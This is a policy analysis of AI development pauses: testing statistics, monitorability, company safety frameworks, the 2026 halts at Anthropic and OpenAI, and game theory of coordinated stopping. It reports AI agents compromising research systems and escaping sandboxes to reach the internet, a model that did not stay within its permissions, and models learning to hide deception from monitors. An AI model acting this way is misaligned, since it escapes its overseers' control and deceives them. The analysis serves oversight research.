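Testing safeguards separately saves a great deal of work only if their misses are unrelated. Suppose a filter and a monitor each miss at most 1 attack in 100. If their misses are unrelated, at most 1 attack in 10,000 gets past both, and a few hundred clean trials of each would be enough to show this. To check that the misses are unrelated, testers would have to try the monitor on attacks that have already beaten the filter. If the filter misses 1 in 100, collecting 300 of those takes about 30,000 attacks, so testing the safeguards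 separately would save little work.

### Monitorability as a condition for going on

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that developers should decide whether to go beyond the first shared threshold mainly based on monitorability. Its 18 November post defined monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out.

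A usable criterion would have to specify both how many cases a monitor catches and how many false alarms it raises. Suppose a monitor flags 190 of 200 test runs in which other records prove that the model cheated, and 10 of 1,000 honest runs. It catches 95 percent of the cheating, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. But if the model cheats in only 100 of a million real runs, the monitor will catch about 95 and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so staff would have to investigate more than 100 alarms for each real case. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI passes potential concerns to automated investigators first, and that its monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computation used to run the monitored models.

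Monitorability is a sensible first condition because much of the other evidence depends on it. Testers check a model's reasoning for signs that it is deliberately underperforming, and the weakest step of the invented safety case was a claim about a monitor. But a company could meet this condition with a model that misbehaves often, as long as the misbehaviour is visible. The company would also have to show that the misbehaviour is rare or that staff can stop it in time. Monitoring a model inside the company also does not protect against thieves who run a stolen copy elsewhere.

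OpenAI chose this condition because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. If the trend continues, each new model will be further from meeting the condition than the last, unless monitoring methods improve faster. Companies can't be sure that money will solve that problem, so the condition could force a real halt. Pachocki's example of a milestone, a successor to today's monitors of written reasoning, is looser because researchers could invent a better monitor that still doesn't work well on the next model.

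### Security conditions

Security seems easier to specify, since a company can at least list the measures it will take. According to Painter, many companies base their lists on levels from a report by RAND, a research organisation. The lower levels match ordinary commercial practice. SL3 is meant to deter hacking groups that don't work for a state, and higher levels to deter states as well.

Commitments at those highest levels are hard to write, partly because people disagree about whether, or for how long, a company can keep out a determined state. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes RAND's finding that this may be impossible without government help. A company that promises to stay paused until it can keep states out may therefore have promised something it can't achieve alone.

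Painter also described the burden on small developers. Some have reached the frontier with fewer than 30 employees, and one person told him that meeting the requirements might mean stopping all other work and moving the whole team to security. Even large companies ask him whether a test measures danger beyond what people could already do with a search engine, and which tests should trigger the stricter requirements. He considered automated AI research an especially strong reason for extreme security, because if a model can improve itself, nobody can confidently rule out that it will gain other dangerous abilities.

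If similar models are already available elsewhere, a company may argue that securing its own model hardly reduces the danger, and that stopping could even increase it. METR's early proposal included an exception that let a company continue in this situation, provided it told the authorities that the risk was intolerable and called for state intervention. Painter thought it quite likely that developers would feel pressure to break their own limits, and wanted them to admit it openly if they could no longer manage the risk. A company that restarts under such an exception has not shown that restarting is safe, and the rule should require it to say so.

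A security condition is easier to check if it names an attacker. For example, it might require that ten professionals with $2 million and help from one employee fail to copy the weights in six months. But this is a single trial, and with n equal to 1, the formula gives an upper bound of 95 percent on the attack's chance of success, so one failed attack proves almost nothing. Evidence of security has to come mainly from examining how the company has designed its systems, with staged attacks to reveal mistakes.

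It is easier to check that security works again after an accident. In October three US government bodies, NIST, the NSA and CISA, published voluntary practices for AI agents that escape their operators' controls. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that operators should confirm that monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work before a restart. These checks would show that the company has restored its safeguards, but not that the safeguards are good enough for a stronger model.

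### A pause that might never end

Hubinger proposed leaving the safety requirement blank for models that might be able to take control from people. Three years later, there is still no accepted test to use as that requirement, so a pause that depended on one would have no foreseeable end.

One reader who replied to the post *RSPs are pauses done right* argued that passing tests for every problem anyone has thought of would not be enough. The developer would also need strong evidence that there are no catastrophic problems nobody has thought of, and if it could not estimate this danger, it should pause until it could. It is hard to imagine what evidence about a very capable model would meet this standard.

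A pause with no foreseeable end can still be worth its cost. In the earlier cost-loss example, a three-month pause cost $2 billion and the harm would have cost $1 trillion. That is about $670 million a month, so the company should stay paused for another month if running the model during that month would have more than about a 0.07 percent chance of causing the harm. The time already spent waiting doesn't change the comparison, although the monthly cost may rise as rivals catch up.

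Companies may rewrite the condition rather than accept a pause of many years. The same reader expected this, and predicted that governments would support them on the grounds that the companies were doing everything reasonable. To counter this, the reader proposed strict default conditions that a company could relax only with a compelling argument that outsiders had reviewed.

Ending a pause in stages also helps. Help Net Security reports that in August OpenAI restored a more limited way for models to run code and assessed jobs individually before letting them resume. Many stayed paused until engineers could move them to safer systems, and OpenAI moved safety research first. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, its largest planned reinforcement-learning run remained on hold while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather evidence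 of alignment. This approach lets safety researchers who need capable models work before a safety case is complete. However, small runs may not reveal what a large one will do.

People also need some sign of whether a long pause is producing progress. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests tracking problems such as deception and exploiting flaws in tasks. Alignment may be relatively easy if remedies keep working as models get larger, but problems that persist despite the remedies are evidence that it is hard. This record would show whether the missing test is likely to take one year or twenty, though it could not end a pause by itself.

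### Training against the measure

Once a company must pass a safety test to resume work, it has a strong reason to train models that pass. If developers reward a model whenever a monitor finds no sign of deception in its reasoning, the model may become more honest, or it may learn to deceive without writing anything suspicious. Either change raises its score, but the second also leaves the monitor unable to detect the deception. OpenAI's September guidelines are meant to avoid this by hiding a model's reasoning from the automated graders that reward the model.

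Repeated attempts can also make a passing result less reliable, even if the company never trains on the test. Suppose an unsafe model has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If the company makes 20 unsafe versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. The company can then release a version that passed, believing it is safe, especially if different teams ran the tests and nobody counted the attempts.

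To keep the overall risk of a lucky pass at 5 percent, a rule could allow each of the 20 attempts a 0.25 percent chance of passing by luck. The natural logarithm of 0.0025 is about −6, so the bound becomes 6/n instead of 3/n. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would then take about 60,000 clean trials for each version.

Tests built from past failures can help determine when to end a pause, but they can miss new kinds of failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long tasks failed in ways that the company's pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. The new tests could show whether the known failures had become rarer. The monitoring may have been more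 valuable because it could also catch failures that OpenAI had not seen before.

The best compromise is probably to publish the claim that a company must prove and the standard of proof, while an outside body keeps the test items secret. That body should replace items after using them and record every attempt. This makes the tests harder to train against, but the public then has to trust the outside body. Even secret tests may stop working as models change. The Free Press Journal reports that Pachocki expects today's methods of auditing alignment to degrade further, and that he wants developers to agree on standards for attacking one another's assumptions in safety cases before they first use a model.

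### Who judges the evidence

A company's own staff can red-team its safety case, or search it for flaws, but somebody still has to decide whether the case is good enough. In 2025 the leading companies kept that decision for themselves. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025), Anthropic would refer high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Google DeepMind would refer them to internal safety councils. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reported to the company's leaders and a committee of its board.

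OpenAI's September guidelines would give several senior leaders a veto over each training run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* names the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The leaders responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff, so that they aren't all held at one level of management.

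Giving each reviewer a veto makes a mistaken restart less likely but causes more delay. Suppose each of three reviewers wrongly judges whether a restart is safe 20 percent of the time, independently of the others. If all three must approve, they approve an unsafe restart 0.8 percent of the time but block a safe one 49 percent of the time. If two approvals are enough, both error rates are about 10 percent. Reviewers who work for the same company and read the same evidence will often make the same mistake, so an outsider's veto is more likely to catch an error than another executive's.

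Hastings-Woodhouse goes further in her plan for a government-run AI project. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could approve or refuse the training of new models. At each checkpoint, a team separate from the people managing the risks would estimate those risks. Technical staff could raise objections through a representative who keeps their names secret, and each objection would have to be resolved, not just recorded. A similar board could judge private companies' cases, but only if the companies agreed to obey it or a law required them to.

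When the judges disagree, work should stay stopped, because the developer is the one asking to take the risk. The rule should also set a deadline for written reasons, so that a reviewer can't block a restart indefinitely by saying nothing. If the dispute is about facts, such as whether a monitor would catch a real break-out, both sides can agree on another test, and on what each result would mean, before anyone runs it. If they disagree about how much risk is acceptable, no test will settle it. As in the earlier example, a company that counts only its own losses may accept ten times as much risk as one that counts everyone's, so it should not make that decision alone.

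## What companies have promised, and what they did at the thresholds

In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reached several of their own thresholds, and in 2026 both halted some of their work. But when they reached a threshold, they mostly responded by strengthening safeguards, while most of the halts followed accidents or were decisions that no written rule required.

### Five halt clauses

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework with thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The commitments were voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds and tests.

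The companies turned this promise into very different clauses. The table compares Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. It includes the date of each version because companies revise these documents often. For example, Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after an accident in July.

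| Company and version | What calls for a halt | What halts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A model that dramatically speeds up AI research, if Anthropic is clearly ahead or its rivals are all demonstrably careful | Development and deployment, as needed | Neither condition may ever hold |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A Critical level of ability in biology, hacking or AI self-improvement | Further development, until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | OpenAI writes the standard |
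| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A model that reaches a critical capability level | Release, until an internal body approves a safety case | Much firmer about release than about training |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe, if Meta cannot reduce the risk enough | Development | A similar model elsewhere may mean that Meta's is not unique |
| xAI, August 2025 | A judgement that running a system would unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe | The running system, temporarily | Covers operation more clearly than training |

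Meta's clause is the bluntest, but it could fail when the danger is greatest, because if two companies build equally dangerous models, each can argue that its own enables nothing unique. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, mentioned pausing development, but only as one option alongside measures such as more precise tests. xAI's clause is mostly useful once a dangerous system is running.

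OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that it announces the change and judges that the overall risk will not rise much. Anthropic's policy had a similar exception until 2026. Such exceptions are understandable for one company but risky when several have them. Suppose company A lowers its safeguards because B has none. C can then cite both A and B to justify lowering its own, and D can cite all three. Each company has followed its own rules, but the industry has weaker safeguards than most companies wanted.

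### How the promises scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gives reasons for each score. Most of the team were staff of SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk.

Under the ideal framework used to score the companies, a company states the probability and severity of harm it will accept and backs this limit with measurable if-then commitments, including one to pause. No company scored above 50 percent on the commitment to halt development.

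Overall scores were low too. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, Cohere last with 8, and the median was 18. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median, so companies could do much better without inventing new practices.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best practice on every criterion |
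|---|---|---|
| Governing risk (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risk (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risk | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risk (including limits and pauses) | 17% | 39% |

The commitment to pause is in the last row, where even the combined best practice is poor. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing, and did not make clear who would make the final decision. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining the risk it would tolerate, which further weakens these commitments, because a promise to stop when risk becomes unacceptable means little without a written definition of acceptable risk.

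Some of the low scores reflect a demanding standard, since aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their methods. Stelling and colleagues also scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was or whether the company kept it, and they acknowledged that the scoring involved judgement. A framework can also change soon after it is scored, as when Anthropic replaced the top-scoring policy less than three months after the study appeared.

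### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Of the five companies, Anthropic had the most detailed pause rule, in a policy it has since replaced. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) repeated the company's 2023 pledge not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

Under the rule, Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless its tests showed that the model was far enough below it. The model then needed stricter safeguards, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Release safeguards had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and security had to protect the weights against attackers who don't work for a state.

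If those safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could use a quicker substitute that gave the same assurance, such as blocking the model's answers on a dangerous subject. If no substitute was good enough, it would withdraw the model and offer customers a weaker one, or delete the weights if the problem was security. During pretraining, it would compare each new model with the one that needed the stricter security. Once the new model was as capable, Anthropic would pause training until that security was in place. Training could continue before the release safeguards were ready.

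Anthropic expected to need the harshest of these steps rarely. In a footnote, it reserved the option to lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. If it did so, it would admit how large the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. Karnofsky, defending the new policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, stressed that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, although people easily got the impression that it had bound itself.

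### Why Anthropic dropped it

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry are more ambitious, and the policy no longer contains a general promise to stop if Anthropic cannot meet them.

The difference is clearest for models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that every developer of such a model make a strong argument that nobody could use it to cause a catastrophe, including attackers backed by the most powerful states and the developer's own staff, up to the chief executive. Developers should also argue that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own. Anthropic's plan for itself is a set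 of projects, and it could complete them all and still be unable to make the arguments it recommends. It will research unusually strong forms of security, log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for problems, assess its models' behaviour systematically, and publish the findings.

Anthropic's main reason for the split is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections determine how fast AI advances, and the company that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

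Anthropic also found the old rules hard to apply. It could no longer specify in detail, in advance, which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold or which safeguards would be enough. Two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. But it conceded that ruling out this ability was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

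Two promises to delay remain in an appendix. Both apply only once Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the threshold for automated research.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses if it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
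- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument themselves, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

These conditions leave out the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and none knows how careful the others are. Anthropic announced in November that it had crossed the threshold for automated research, so its models now count as highly capable. But according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei believes leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI complained the same day that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards, and Anthropic presumably has the same difficulty. On the public evidence, neither promise requires Anthropic to delay anything.

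### The critics' reply

Transformer headlined its February report on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. In June, Anthropic made another conditional promise, offering to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* repeats its writer's criticism from that time, that the pledge "never has to be kept, because one of them never will".

Anthropic is right that pausing alone removes only part of the danger, but doing so can still be worthwhile. In the earlier cost-loss example, if rivals account for four-fifths of the risk, a lone pause removes only a fifth of it, so the threshold for pausing rises from 0.2 to 1 percent. The company should still pause if the risk is above that level.

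But Anthropic goes further and argues that a lone pause could leave the world less safe, in which case no probability of harm would justify one. This claim depends on how much good Anthropic does by staying at the frontier. Amodei offers some evidence from recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that after a few such messages those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He concedes that a company that isn't in the lead still has this influence, though less of it. Mowshowitz points to that concession because it means Anthropic could slow down and keep some of its influence. He also considers the standard Anthropic sets for others woefully inadequate, and if he is right, spreading it does less good.

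The old footnote is harder for Anthropic to explain away. It already covered careless rivals, and it applied only when one was passing a threshold, or about to, without proper safeguards. Anthropic gave up the general promise in version 3.0 before that had happened. Under the new policy, it no longer has to point to such a rival and needs only to lack strong evidence about its competitors.

In exchange, the new policy gives outsiders and staff more to check. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on what rivals are doing, the report must be approved by both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company. These rules make a bad decision easier to spot, but they don't define which risks would be too high.

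### Four revisions in four months

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July. Version 3.1 made explicit that the company may pause whenever it sees fit, even if the policy doesn't require a pause. Version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research changed repeatedly. Version 3.1 of its policy defined the threshold partly as AI doubling the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, developers use three times as much computation after a year and become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. At double the rate, they would make two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

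Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July, added that the threshold is not crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. For example, if a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress but AI tools kept it at its normal level, AI has doubled the rate compared with what it would have been. Anthropic might have counted this as crossing the threshold in April, but the July version rules that out.

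Anthropic reasoned that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, whereas a steady trend may simply continue. That is fair, but the revision also made the threshold harder to reach just as the company was approaching it. Anthropic still declared the threshold crossed four months later, but by then the pause pledge was gone, so the declaration had fewer consequences for the company.

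### Thresholds that led to safeguards

The first threshold crossings went roughly as the designers of if-then commitments had hoped. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached its biology threshold, so it released the model under ASL-3 safeguards. That July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in hacking, the first model it had treated that way in that area. In all three cases, the company lacked proof of the dangerous ability, acted as a precaution, and went ahead with the release.

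No company had to pause, because each judged that its safeguards were ready. This may show that the frameworks pushed companies to prepare safeguards in time. Anthropic, for example, published plans for its ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024, seven months before it needed them. The plans included real-time filters on requests and answers, slower checks afterwards, and special access for trusted users.

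But Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 and had to meet it. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have or can request access to the systems that handle the model's weights. Anthropic argued that the biological danger comes from large numbers of users, who are more likely to get past a model's refusals than to steal its weights, so a few employees hardly affect the risk. The argument is reasonable for that threat, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier, when the company had no launch to prepare for.

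Anthropic also did not fully follow its earlier procedures. When it reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late, left out some basic elicitation techniques, and not designed its tests in one area to establish the safety margin it had promised. It considered the added risk minimal and responded partly by making the rules more flexible, including by extending the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. If abilities double every four months, they grow 2.8-fold in six months, compared with 1.7-fold in three.

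### How OpenAI released a model at its highest level

OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. In hacking, a model is roughly Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. GPT-6 Astra tested whether OpenAI would treat Critical as the limit it appears to be.

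On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached Critical in hacking. Help Net Security reports that the company then extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools and applied its strictest controls to the model. Some of Astra's training and evaluation already met the new standards, while other work stayed paused. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company declared on 1 September that Astra had reached Critical. Two days later, it began releasing the model to selected customers, but reserved the full hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

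The framework permitted this because its halt is conditional. The 2025 version required OpenAI to stop further development until it had written a standard for Critical safeguards. Once OpenAI wrote one and judged that Astra met it, the rule no longer prevented training or release. OpenAI had also treated Astra as possibly Critical for 25 days before confirming the level. By the time the finding was official, the company considered the safeguards ready, so no halt followed.

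This was still the closest that any company had come to an evaluation-triggered pause. Early evidence of a dangerous ability led OpenAI to stop work that did not meet stricter controls, and to restart it as each system improved. But the process had no judge other than OpenAI. The company set the threshold, ran the main tests, wrote the standard for the safeguards, and decided less than four weeks after the first warning that it had met that standard. Outsiders cannot tell whether it worked quickly or set a low standard.

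### The halts of 2026

The table lists the main halts that Anthropic and OpenAI made public in 2026.

| When and who | What stopped | What set it off | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June, Anthropic | General release of its Mythos model | Management judgement | Release |
| From 20 July, OpenAI | A service used to run code in training, and use of frontier models in research wherever they could run code or reach the internet | Accident | Review of each job under tighter controls |
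| August, OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks, and the largest planned run for longer | The July accident, and early evidence that Astra might be Critical | Tighter security, tests of it and wider monitoring; the largest run restarted on 28 August |
| August, Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments, and hacking tests by outsiders | Probably the accidents it had disclosed in July | The pause in training environments lasted several weeks |
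| 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | Accident | Repairs, after tests of its defences |
| Late September, OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October | Internal safety tests | No new date when the news broke |
| November to January, Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Management judgement | Anthropic's own satisfaction, in January at the earliest |

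A preset capability threshold played a clear part in only one of these cases, the August pause at OpenAI, and even there an accident came first. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the company shut down the service it used to run code in training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research systems. OpenAI then let work resume job by job. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning was in addition to this shutdown.

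OpenAI presented that pause as fulfilling its promise to respond to any unacceptable safety risk, including by slowing or stopping work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. Because the promise has no threshold, test or list of activities, it can cover an accident that nobody wrote a test for, but nobody outside the company can show that OpenAI has broken it.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra followed a test result. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model did not reliably stay within what it had permission to do. That finding is about the model's behaviour, while the thresholds in OpenAI's framework are about what a model can do. It isn't public whether OpenAI had set a pass mark beforehand or whether its leaders judged the results bad enough after seeing them. The case suggests that frameworks need thresholds for misbehaviour as well as ability,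 since poor behaviour was enough to stop a release and a Critical level of hacking ability had not been.

### How OpenAI's September pause ended

OpenAI's September pause began after a research model reached the internet through a configuration error. The company restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

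Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in publicly available software and mistakes in OpenAI's own set-up, which let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. Engineers fixed these problems, tightened network restrictions, and improved monitoring and the means of shutting systems down. OpenAI was also somewhat reassured, because it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

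The word "trivially" matters because the most capable models are also the ones most likely to manage something harder. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that training now runs without internet access, which is a stronger protection than any single repair. It also reports that a separate review earlier in the year by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One of them could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it uses, but they had not verified this.

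So OpenAI ended the pause on its own judgement that it had repaired its defences, without a published criterion. Outsiders learned of the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. If rivals had also paused, as Alaga and Schuett's scheme would require, they would have still been waiting after OpenAI had restarted.

### A delay that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic's postponed training run has the opposite weakness, because the company announced a restart date but nobody outside it can confirm that anything stopped. Tech Trenches points out that no outsider saw the original November date, and none will see the run begin. Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough, and Amodei has said he will extend the delay if they are not.

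Anthropic's share-sale prospectus gives some independent reason to believe the delay is real. In the prospectus, filed on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that it had recently chosen to put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to better protect its weights against theft. A false statement there would carry legal risk, and Tech Trenches accepts for that reason that something did change. But the filing also shows that Anthropic had chosen to delay at least five weeks before Amodei announced the delay as a step towards pacing the frontier.

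The delay's effect on the company's competitive position is harder to judge. Amodei calls six weeks substantial, given how close the leading companies are to each other. Tech Trenches replies that the company kept releasing the products that bring in revenue on schedule, including two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The longer hold on Mythos probably set the company back more. Amodei wrote in October that it had likely used up a significant part of a lead of several months.

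Anthropic's shares closed almost 16 percent higher on the day of the announcement, which makes the delay a poor test of whether the company would accept a serious loss. The rise doesn't show that investors expected the delay to cost nothing, because Anthropic joined major stock indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy.

Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February but has held back work at least three times since. Karnofsky's side can take this as evidence that a company doesn't need a binding promise to act cautiously. The critics can answer that Anthropic chose the timing, length and conditions each time, and that it is not known to have stopped in any of these cases while a competitor was about to overtake it.

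## Getting competing developers to stop together

Frontier companies compete for the same customers, staff and investors, so a company considering a pause has to guess what its rivals will do in the meantime. No company paused after the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month halt. Felstead (2026) says in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

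### A game between two companies

Suppose two equally advanced companies, A and B, must each decide whether to pause after a test has found something dangerous. The table uses invented numbers to rate each outcome for each company, counting both its profits and the harm it would suffer.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A continues | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

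Two companies, A and B, each choose whether to pause or continue scaling. If B pauses, A gets a payoff of 3 by pausing and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by continuing. A does better by continuing in both cases, and the same is true for B. They therefore both continue and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if they both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to pause doesn't help by itself, because each company would still gain by breaking it.

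A penalty can help. Let F be the penalty for continuing during a pause, in the same units as the table, and let q be the probability that somebody catches the company and makes it pay. Continuing is then worth qF less on average. If B pauses, A compares 3 with 4 − qF, and if B continues, A compares 0 with 1 − qF. In both cases pausing is at least as good when

qF ≥ 1

If outsiders would catch a secret training run one time in four, the penalty F has to be at least 4, which is everything the company could get by racing ahead alone. If they would catch it half the time, a penalty of 2 is enough. Improving detection is often more practical than raising the penalty, since few companies could pay, and few courts would impose, a fine as large as the full payoff from racing ahead. Detection is currently slow. When OpenAI ended its September pause, outsiders took three weeks to find out.

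Companies can also punish a violation by never cooperating again. Let r be the probability that each round is followed by another. If both companies keep pausing, each can expect a total of 3/(1 − r). A company that breaks the agreement gets 4 once and then 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 4 + r/(1 − r). Keeping the agreement is at least as good if r is a third or more. Companies that expect to compete for years easily meet this condition. It fails if a company believes that its next model could build successors faster than anyone could follow, because there would be no later round in which to punish it.

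The game changes if winning alone is worth less than a joint pause. Winning the race is worth little to a company that can't control its model, so suppose that continuing alone is worth 2 instead of 4. A now prefers to pause if B pauses, but still prefers to continue if B continues, so either outcome can last. A's choice depends on whether it trusts B to pause. If A thinks that B will pause with probability t, pausing is worth 3t and continuing is worth 2t + (1 − t), so A should pause if t is more than a half.

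More rivals make this harder. If any one of four rivals could spoil the pause, A needs a better than even chance that all four will stop. If their decisions are independent, A must be about 84 percent confident that each will stop. Anthropic's offer in June to slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same makes sense in this second game, in which companies need proof of each other's behaviour more than penalties.

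Which game the companies are playing depends on how dangerous they think the model is. If they all believe an alarming test result, it could lower the value they put on winning alone and move them from the first game to the second. A pause that isn't triggered by a test doesn't have this advantage.

### The company that finds the danger

Both games assume that everybody knows about the danger, but one company usually finds it first, on its own computers. That company is probably ahead of the others, so continuing is worth more to it than the 1 in the table, say 3.5. Reporting the danger would start a joint pause worth at most 3 to the company, and perhaps less, because it has to contain the model and its rivals will probably restart first. The company therefore gains at least 0.5 by keeping quiet.

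The penalty F for hiding a result therefore needs to satisfy only qF ≥ 0.5, but q, the chance of discovery, is likely to be much lower than for a large training run. A training run uses a lot of electricity and involves many people, while only a few people may know about a bad test result. If q is 5 percent, F has to be at least 10. Companies in other industries have hidden unfavorable information. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

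A company can also test half-heartedly so that it finds nothing it would have to hide. The best remedy for both problems is to have an outsider run the decisive tests and report the results. Protecting whistleblowers raises q. A rule could also reduce the disadvantage of reporting, for instance by barring rivals from restarting before the company that reported. Competition authorities similarly give lenient treatment to the first cartel member that confesses.

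A company could also cheat by triggering a pause dishonestly. Alaga and Schuett warn that a leading company might do this to hold back its competitors, and that a company that is behind might want a pause so it can catch up. They think open testing and whistleblowing would make such deception riskier, since several teams would probably have to take part.

### Four versions of a coordinated pause

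Alaga and Schuett's four versions of the scheme differ mainly in who can make a company stop.

| Version | Who runs the tests | What a company risks by continuing | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Developers or outsiders | Bad publicity | Each developer |
| Agreement among developers | An outside auditor | A penalty under the contract | The developers together |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | Exposure by the auditor, and a breach of contract | The auditor |
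| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | Fines | A regulator |

In the voluntary version, developers publish their test results before they release a model, and researchers and the public press them to stop if the results look bad. This version is the easiest to start and can adapt quickly, but Alaga and Schuett would prefer any of the others and would accept this one only until something stronger is possible. A company can ignore the pressure or choose tests that its models will pass, and even one company that doesn't take part might cause severe harm.

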